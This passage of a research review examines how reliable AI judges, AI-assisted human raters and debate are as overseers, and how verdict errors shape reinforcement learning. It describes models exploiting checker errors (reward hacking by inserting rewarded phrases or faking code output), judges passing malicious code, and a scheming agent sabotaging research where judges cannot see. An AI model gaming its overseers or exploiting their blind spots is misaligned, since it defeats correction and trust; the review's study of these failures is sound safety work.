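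Models that program well may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. For GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the ratio fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect, and perhaps most of it for some judges.

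HealthBench tests advice in 5,000 medical conversations, using criteria that often call for an opinion. Because there are no certain answers, the researchers compared each judge with the majority verdict of five judges, which may itself be wrong. After correcting for general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overscored its own outputs by nearly 11 points on a 100-point scale relative to that verdict, and GPT-5 did so by between 4 and 5. The Llama judges scored their own outputs more harshly than those of other models.

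Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria that described a fault, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. Safety rules usually describe faults too, and judging whether a chatbot should have told someone to go to hospital is close to giving a safety verdict.

The panel vote lowered the ratio for four of the five models on LiveCodeBench, but GPT-5's failures were still about four times as likely to pass as those of unrelated models. On IFEval, none of the individual reductions was statistically clear.

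The results on recognition support Panickssery and colleagues' findings. On LiveCodeBench, nine open-weight judges had a combined ratio of 1.88 for outputs they correctly identified as their own, and 0.72 for those they failed to identify. This correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes the difference, since the outputs a judge recognises may differ in other ways.

It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results after their correction. When Pombal and colleagues set a reasoning effort for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92% and its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio can rise even as a judge improves, if its errors on other models' outputs fall faster than its errors on its own outputs.

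### Verdicts about harm

Nobody seems to have measured this ratio on harmful outputs with human labels as the standard. The closest studies give a mixed picture.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to requests that could put children at risk. Its three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were also among the seven models tested, so each judged its own answers. The scoring formula gives Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight and Gemini 5%, because these weights best matched human labels. Another Claude model, Fable 5, had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3%. That could reflect safer answers, a lenient judge or both. The panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other (κ = 0.55 and 0.52), but overall agreement can hide leniency towards one family of models.

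*MHSafeEval* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge whether AI counsellors' replies were harmful. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of replies from Gemini 2.5, which the researchers took as a sign that neither judge favoured its own family. This is weak evidence, because agreement could fall by the same amount for both counsellors if each judge were more lenient towards its own family. On replies from five of the eight counsellor models, the judges agreed about half the time, the rate expected from coin flips.

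Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated the same action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was usually strongest when the model had produced the action itself, so a test on prepared examples can miss it.

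This is direct evidence of leniency in verdicts about risk, though it concerns the format of the conversation as well as authorship. Developers can avoid most of this leniency by showing the output to the judge in a fresh conversation, but that won't help with mistakes the judge misses regardless of format.

### When the overseer is a copy of the model

In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is an amplified version of the model it oversees, so every output it judges in training comes from that model. Suppose a developer tests the overseer on other models' failures and it wrongly passes 10% of them. If its self-preference ratio is 1.5, it will wrongly pass 15% of the failures it judges in training.

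Model judges also tend to make errors on questions they would get wrong themselves. A model that doesn't know two cleaning products react dangerously may recommend mixing them, and a copy with the same gap will approve the advice. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that judges that answered more accurately also tended to judge more accurately (correlations from 0.71 to 0.90). In the cleaning example, the amplified model also runs the search for failures, so that search has the same weakness.

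Amplification is meant to close such gaps, but none of these studies tested an amplified judge, so the problem may be smaller than their figures suggest. A copy may also have an advantage when the model knowingly gives a harmful answer, because the copy has the same knowledge and could object.

Hubinger's suggestion of using an older, trusted version as the judge means a model isn't judged by an exact copy of itself, but the older version may share the family's blind spots. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to accept failed solutions from GPT-oss-120B as failed solutions from unrelated models. An older version may also be too weak to judge a newer one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, cites a model that judged answers without an answer key and caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong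 one.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Judges from other companies would help more if they made different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether they do, using nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

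The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as little as the panel's. Kohli calculated it in three steps:

1. For each judge, mark every item 1 if the verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right.
2. For each pair of judges, calculate the correlation between their marks, called φ (phi). It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.
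3. Average φ over all pairs and, for a panel of k judges, calculate k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

If three judges are each wrong on 20 items out of 100 and their errors are independent, any two of them would both be wrong on about 4 items. If any two are instead both wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors is φ = (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5, and the panel has 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 effective votes.

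The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391). Copies of one model that always erred together would have a φ of 1 and would count as one vote, however many an overseer consulted.

Individually, the nine judges were wrong on 28 to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, their majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge (71.8%). All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such pair. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

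Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, as the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. Rewording the prompt barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on two other language datasets and on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

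Some items are hard for everyone, which makes errors coincide even if the judges have nothing else in common. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, but difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer groups. A deeper objection is that the models may share a stricter reading of "contradiction" than the public. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the mistakes were calling something a contradiction when most people had not. This would still be a systematic error for a developer who wanted the public's reading, but a clearer definition might remove it.

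The figure of two votes comes from tasks about language and answer quality, so it may not hold for safety. Some evidence closer to safety points to the same problem. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports that a majority vote of ten judges identified toxic text with 69.5% accuracy, while a method allowing for correlated votes reached 79.2%. Pombal and colleagues also found shared false passes on IFEval and LiveCodeBench. On criteria that every model's output had failed, the judges still agreed more than chance would predict (alpha was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench), which means they tended to pass the same failures.

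Voting helps least when all the judges are biased in the same direction. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Youden's index for such a judge is about 0.2. Taking a majority vote helped only slightly.

Shared mistakes also weaken the common check of training against one judge and testing with another. In Kohli's study, the two judges with the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.60), came from different companies. Their error rates and this correlation imply that Gemini was wrong on about 74% of the items Claude got wrong, compared with 32% if their errors had been independent. At that rate, a developer using Gemini to check Claude's verdicts would catch only about a quarter of Claude's mistakes.

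## Does AI assistance make human verdicts steadier?

Raters who see the same AI suggestion agree with one another more, mainly because they agree with the AI. They often become more accurate too, but they rarely do better than the AI alone, and they pick up many of its mistakes. Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure has shown some promise, as has having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Nearly all of this evidence comes from fact-checking, quizzes and text labelling, so it bears only indirectly on safety verdicts.

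### Written critiques

One simple form of help is a written critique, in which a model lists an output's faults for a person to use when giving a verdict. This should work if checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, introduced CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code.

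Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recount in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that lists more faults also tends to invent more of them.

Critiques can make raters agree for good or bad reasons. Two raters who would have missed a fault may both notice it once the critic names it. They may also both accept a fault the critic invented.

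### Confirming a drafted verdict

An assistant can also draft the verdict itself, leaving a person to accept or change it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers. The main task was to mark which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, came up in each of 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

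When annotators did not see GPT-4's suggestions, 40% of the labels it had chosen were applied by a majority of them. With suggestions, that share rose to between 81 and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, but they reported more confidence in their answers.

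These themes had no independently correct labels, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people overlook. But its suggestions changed the labels enough to alter what a researcher would conclude. The majority found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts when working alone and in 19 after seeing GPT-4's suggestions as text.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. A developer who checks a safety judge against verdicts that the judge drafted would overestimate it in the same way.

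### Ten raters with one assistant

Agreement and individual accuracy can both rise while the combined verdict gets worse. Suppose ten raters each misjudge 20% of outputs independently, so any two agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). All ten then get the same assistant, which misjudges 10% of outputs. Each rater accepts the assistant's draft verdict nine times out of ten, at random, and otherwise decides alone, as before.

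| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of one rater | 20% | 11% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 95% |
| Error rate of the majority verdict (ties broken at random) | 2% | 10% |

When raters use the assistant, nearly all of them misjudge the outputs it misjudges, so voting no longer cancels their mistakes. Their random error has become systematic, and ten votes provide little more information than one, much as with Kohli's panel of model judges.

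A developer who collects one verdict per output would still benefit from this assistant on average, because it lowers each rater's error rate from 20% to 11%. But most of the remaining errors come from the assistant, and a model in training can learn those errors.

### When help makes raters disagree

Help that doesn't suggest an answer may not increase agreement among raters. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave seven computer science graduate students the reasoning that AI models had written in response to harmful requests. The students had to predict whether each model's final answer would be unsafe. Only one of the two groups could study 100 labelled examples first.

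On 60 test items, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.29 in the group with examples and 0.50 in the group without. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76% and 78%. In interviews, some students said they relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning, which had no consistent relation to safety. Others found the examples impossible to learn from or didn't go back to them. The students may therefore have drawn different lessons from the same material.

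The two groups had only seven people in total, so one unusual student could account for much of the gap in kappa. The experiment also tested help from a set of examples rather than from an AI assistant. Still, it gives reason not to assume that more guidance leads to more agreement, especially when the examples contain no clear pattern.

### Following a wrong assistant

Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how often people accept an assistant's wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered once alone and again after questioning an older OpenAI model. They knew the model was usually right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly.

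Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Copying the model's own answers would have given them 75%. When the model's answer was wrong, participants still got the question right in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both, so some of them were checking what it said.

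In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This is consistent with confirmation bias, in which people who already expect an answer to be right give more weight to whatever supports it.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on the factual questions after longer conversations. The participants may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the participant knows, and it doesn't involve judging whether the model's arguments are sound.

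### Sending only uncertain cases to people

People add most where they are better than the AI, and the AI's own confidence can help find those cases. The developer accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and asks people when it is low. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by having raters mark 1,918 sentences from real chatbot answers as accurate or inaccurate. They took the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

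The AI rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of its usable verdicts that matched its majority verdict. The experiment then compared it with online workers:

- Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7%. Individual workers were right on 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several workers was right on 80.6%.
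- On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5%, and the workers' majority was right on 71.3%.
- Using the workers' majority on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain is about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to report the result, so the gain would probably be smaller on new material. The AI is also several generations old, and people may have an advantage over newer models on fewer sentences.

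Mistakes that people never review are a greater problem for training. These figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident about roughly 125 of them. More than half of its mistakes would therefore enter the training signal without review. Routing by confidence catches close calls, but it misses cases where the AI gives the same wrong verdict every time.

Routing the hard cases to people also changes what their agreement means. They are likely to disagree more on these cases, so their measured agreement could fall even as the combined system becomes more accurate.

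### What the assistant shows

Jain and colleagues then compared nine forms of help with no help on the uncertain sentences, with an average of 72 workers per group. The table shows how accurate individual workers were on the 280 sentences, both overall and split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| Help shown | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
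| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in the last row. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right and worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quotes alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotes were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Of the nine forms of assistance, only search results with quotes gave a statistically clear improvement overall.

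The researchers did not report agreement between workers, but a follow-up with 264 workers gives indirect evidence of it. Individual workers who saw the quotes were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, and their majority verdict was right on 84.5%. A majority of five raters with that individual accuracy would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 75.1% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. The quotes therefore seem to have left workers' errors fairly independent, unlike the drafted verdicts in the worked example.

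In a later round, workers who had practised the task judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. On the uncertain sentences, quotes no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy worth as much as the hourly wage did not stop workers from following the AI when it was wrong. A developer would have to keep testing a form of help after introducing it, because the raters change.

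### Debate with a human judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Supporters of debate expect the honest debater to have an advantage, because the other has to keep a false story consistent while an equally capable opponent looks for flaws. Experiments usually compare debate with advice from a single AI, which argues for an assigned answer that is correct about half the time.

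For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them. The judges could question the AI systems, which could cite sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments in five experiments with 507 people in total. They deliberately included about equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic.

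| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate also helped judges keep correct verdicts. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. When judges from either group started with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, they kept it only 49% of the time.

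The improvement in Carro and colleagues' debate group was statistically significant, but that group started about ten points lower than the group with a single adviser. The two groups finished nine points apart. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues' result, based on 448 debates, is stronger evidence that debate helps.

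However, both studies favour debate by comparing it with an adviser assigned the wrong side half the time, which is much less useful than an ordinary assistant that gives its best answer. When Jain and colleagues showed workers a case for each verdict on the uncertain sentences, accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% for workers with no help. The workers may have ignored the long texts, and the AI had no training in arguing both sides. Recchia and colleagues also showed some participants arguments for both answers. These participants did better when the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall.

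Neither debate study reports how often two people gave the same verdict on the same debate, but the accuracy figures suggest they often disagreed. If two judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on only 58% of debates. When judges disagree, voting can help. In Carro and colleagues' study, the majority verdict of small groups was right 62.5% of the time after debate, and 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further gain.

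Pressure to agree can reduce accuracy. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave each copy a true or false belief about the topic, and made the panels reach a consensus after the debate. Accuracy fell from 49% before the panels' discussions to 44% afterward. It fell most, from 93% to 82%, in panels where most members had started with the true belief. Judges in the minority gave up their view 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority.

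### What debate theory assumes about the final judge

A full debate about a complicated answer could go on indefinitely, so in the theory the debaters break the answer into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat until the dispute is simple enough for a person to settle. That person's verdict decides who wins the whole debate and which behaviour training rewards.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what this verdict has to be like. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. In practice, a model that imitates human judges would settle most of the disputes. The case makes three assumptions about these verdicts:

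- Random errors average out over the course of training.
- Systematic errors stay below some limit. This applies both to the human judge's errors about the facts and to the model's errors in imitating the human.
- Small changes in the probabilities given to the smaller claims don't change the final conclusion.

The researchers expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to get, and they don't yet know how low systematic error needs to be.

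Random and systematic errors should be treated differently because debaters choose which claim reaches the judge. If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in 20% of debates, honesty still wins 80% of the time and remains the better strategy. Suppose instead that the judge is reliable except on 1% of claims, which they always get wrong. An honest argument that rests on 100 small claims then has a 63% chance of including at least one that the judge gets wrong, and a dishonest opponent can win by disputing it. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, who show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk.

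Giving every final judge the same AI assistant could therefore make debate less safe. The theory allows for random errors by the judges but not for systematic ones, and a shared assistant would reduce the random errors while giving all the judges the same systematic errors.

### Where a few errors are tolerable

Even if all these assumptions hold, debate training would only limit how often the agent goes wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their case to settings where a small number of bad actions can't cause unacceptable harm. If an agent with error rate ε takes n actions before a reset, the expected number of bad actions is εn. The argument holds only if εn is well below Z, the number of bad actions that effective sabotage would require. For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% would take ten bad actions on average. That may be acceptable if sabotage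 requires 100 bad actions, but not if it requires one.

The case cautiously assumes that every error does as much harm as it could, since a scheming agent might misbehave exactly where the judge can't detect it. It also involves resetting the agent's data centre between runs so that errors can't add up across runs.

The agent's final research paper must also pass every one of several debates about whether it is sound. If judges wrongly pass an unsound paper 10% of the time, at random, three debates reduce the chance of accepting it to 0.1%. More debates don't help if the paper contains a flaw that fools the judges every time. Random false alarms also accumulate, so with a false-alarm rate of 10% per debate, ten debates would reject 65% of sound papers.

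This demands much less of the overseer than Christiano's worst-case proposal, where a single bad action can be too many (Z = 1). Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgments, which many safety verdicts depend on.

One idea for extending the argument to high-stakes settings rests on the hope that human judges make fewer errors about the most severe failures, so that the errors left after training would be minor. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed most about the most severe cases, which is a small piece of evidence against this.

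## What do wrong verdicts do to the model trained on them?

Random errors in verdicts usually slow training without changing its direction, as long as the overseer separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs better than chance. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous, and in one experiment such an error destroyed a model's ability to do arithmetic. Most of this research uses maths and code, where researchers know the right answers, so it applies to safety verdicts mainly by analogy.

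### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when the overseer passes its output and 0 when the overseer flags it. Let a be the false-alarm rate and f the false-pass rate. An acceptable output then earns 1 − a on average, and an unacceptable one earns f. The model learns from the gap between them:

(1 − a) − f = 1 − a − f = J

This is Youden's index, J, which equals 1 for a perfect overseer. An overseer who passes 15% of unacceptable outputs and flags 10% of acceptable ones gives the unacceptable outputs an average reward of 0.15 and the acceptable ones 0.90. J is then 0.75, so the gap between the two rewards is three quarters of what it would be under a perfect overseer. J is 0 for an overseer who passes everything or decides by coin toss, and negative for one who passes unacceptable outputs more often than acceptable ones.

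Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a smaller gap does under a common training method, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If p is the share of answers to a prompt that are unacceptable, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

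- If J is above 0, unacceptable answers become rarer and eventually disappear.
- If J is 0, the model learns nothing and its behaviour drifts.
- If J is below 0, training goes into reverse and unacceptable answers take over.

Training reaches the same end point for any J above 0, and random errors affect only how long it takes. Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. By the same rule, it needs about a third more when J is 0.75.

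That rule is too optimistic when failures are rare, because false alarms also raise σ. When half the answers are unacceptable, σ is about 0.5 with or without the errors. When 1% are unacceptable, σ is 0.10 under perfect verdicts and 0.31 under the overseer with J = 0.75, which makes training about four times slower. Out of 1,000 answers, this overseer flags eight or nine real failures and 99 acceptable answers, so the failures are hard to pick out. Rad and colleagues' equations imply that, late in training, doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining failures to a quarter without false alarms but only to a half with them. Safety training aims to remove rare failures, so a developer may well stop before the last of them are gone.

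### Do models catch up?

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python while corrupting its test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above 0 and fell when J was below 0, but models trained with many errors did not catch up with those trained with fewer during the experiment. At J = 0.3, false passes did somewhat more damage than false alarms. Gupta and Joshi, in a survey of 58 studies, report that the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes, 16.0 when most were false alarms, and 20.8 with correct rewards.

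Lv, Xie and colleagues (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions and reversed the rewards for every answer to a random 40% of them, which lowers J to 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, making J zero, the model failed to learn.

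This tolerance depends on what the model already knows. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, and its score peaked at 70.2% before falling. The model must have learned most of the maths before this training, which mainly brought out what it already knew. Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker at maths, collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4.

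Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so the model should have learned nothing. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest more than half the time.

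*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the idea that bad data is nearly harmless, arguing that the "wrong" data in earlier studies was partly correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of one set of supposedly wrong labels were right. In experiments with truly wrong labels, taken from the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. These errors followed the model's existing misconceptions, so they were not random.

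### One bad verdict in a group

The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed among the answers to a prompt. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs and corrupted 10% of the test results in several ways. Reversing the results for a whole group of answers lowered performance by less than one percentage point. Reversing them for individual answers or individual tests lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points, though the researchers ran most of these comparisons only once or twice.

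If a model gives eight answers to one prompt and all are unacceptable, correct verdicts score each one 0. The model learns nothing from them because no answer scores better than the rest. It also learns nothing if the overseer wrongly passes all eight, since they all score 1. But if the overseer wrongly passes only one, that answer's score is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, and training strongly reinforces it.

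Safety training can suffer from both kinds of error. In Liu and colleagues' attacker–defender loop, a wrong label on a prompt distorts the rewards for every answer to it. A judge that misreads a single answer makes the individual kind of error, which is more harmful. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt was repeated, so their results don't cover a judge that misreads the same prompt or answer every time.

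### When training can't close the gap

Many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, random errors can leave a permanent mark. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the standard formula for the best balance between reward and penalty, in which the original probability of each output is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. When errors are random, the average rewards for acceptable and unacceptable outputs differ by J, so

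new odds of an unacceptable output = original odds × e^(−J/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that starts with 10% unacceptable outputs, and set β to 0.2. Perfect verdicts bring the failure rate down to 0.07%. With J = 0.75, it stops at 0.26%, more than three times as high, however long training continues.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with this kind of penalty in which random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the task. Part of that loss may have come from turning off a standard safeguard, because turning it back on recovered about six points.

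### A good average can hide a blind spot

All these calculations assume that every unacceptable output has the same chance of slipping through. Suppose instead that the overseer is easily reassured by an opening warning. It flags 10% of acceptable outputs, as before, and passes unacceptable ones at the following rates:

| Unacceptable outputs | Share of all unacceptable outputs | False-pass rate | J |
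|---|---|---|---|
| With an opening warning | 10% | 96% | −0.06 |
| Without one | 90% | 6% | 0.84 |
| All | 100% | 15% | 0.75 |

The overall J is still 0.75, but an unacceptable output with a warning now earns 0.96 on average, more than the 0.90 that an acceptable output earns. Training will remove most unacceptable outputs without a warning and favour those with one, if the model can reliably produce them. Once half of the model's unacceptable outputs open with a warning, the overall false-pass rate is 51% and J is 0.39. When all of them do, J is −0.06, even though the overseer is judging exactly as it did at the start. A judge that stops enforcing some rules when given a long list could have a similar blind spot for each rule it neglects.

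The developer may see only a rising pass rate. Suppose the pass rate rises from 80% to 90% during training, while the share of passed outputs that are unacceptable rises from 5% to 20%. The share of all outputs that pass and are acceptable then falls from 76% to 72%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect whether an overseer has passed unacceptable outputs. Two cases can have identical verdicts even if every output the overseer passed is acceptable in one and some are unacceptable in the other. The rewards and the updates to the model are then the same in both cases, so the training records are identical. The proof assumes that the record contains no information about acceptability other than the verdicts. A developer can get around this limit by having a more reliable source check some of the outputs.

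### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a model can exploit a checker's errors. They trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect apart from one error they had added. After training, the models answered new questions with the following accuracy:

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
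|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing a word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

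The models inserted the rewarded words and also changed how they answered. When the polite word was rewarded, they began their answers courteously and then mostly reasoned correctly, but nearly every answer passed, so the verdicts gave little signal for improving further. When the programming word was rewarded, they began writing imitation computer code and inventing its output. The wrong verdicts rewarded this habit, which interfered with doing sums, and the models lost the ability they started with.

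To find out which errors do this, the researchers rewarded about 60 different phrases, one per training run. The outcome depended mostly on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question. Common phrases that went with bad answers usually led to collapse, while common phrases that went with good answers led to a plateau. Of two phrases with almost the same link to bad answers, the one that appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start drove accuracy down to about 2%, while the one that appeared in 5.9% faded away and left accuracy at 89%.

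Average error rates did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers narrowed the range of wrong answers the checker accepted to near misses on one side of the right answer. The checker then made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models were worse, probably because the one-sided error pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. A developer who fixes half of a judge's false passes could likewise make training worse if the remaining ones all err in the same direction.

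Systematic false alarms were less harmful, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated words in a way that confused the language detector. In safety training, a judge that flags every answer on a medical topic might similarly teach a model to refuse medical questions.

### A wrong verdict every time

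An error can be safer when it is less consistent. When the checker passed answers with the programming word only 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but no longer collapsed. At 50%, they stopped exploiting the word and did almost as well as with a perfect checker. This fits Youden's index (J). If every answer with the word passes, J among those answers is 0, and the model gains nothing by getting the sum right. If half of the wrong ones fail, J is 0.5, so right answers get more reward on average.

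A safety judge's consistency can therefore be a weakness. If the judge passes a certain kind of dangerous answer on every run, it reliably rewards the model for producing it. If it passes that answer only half the time, the average reward is lower, and training can favor answers that pass more often. Randomness doesn't make the judge accurate, but it can keep the dangerous answer from earning the most reward.

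A model can exploit an error only if it comes across it during training. In one version of the experiment, a chatbot-style model never wrote the programming word, so that error had no effect. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, showed the same delays, plateaus and collapses as the smaller ones.

### Errors that spread

Li and colleagues tested whether a mistake that a checker accepts on many prompts does more harm than one it accepts on a single prompt. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They kept the number of accepted errors the same and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

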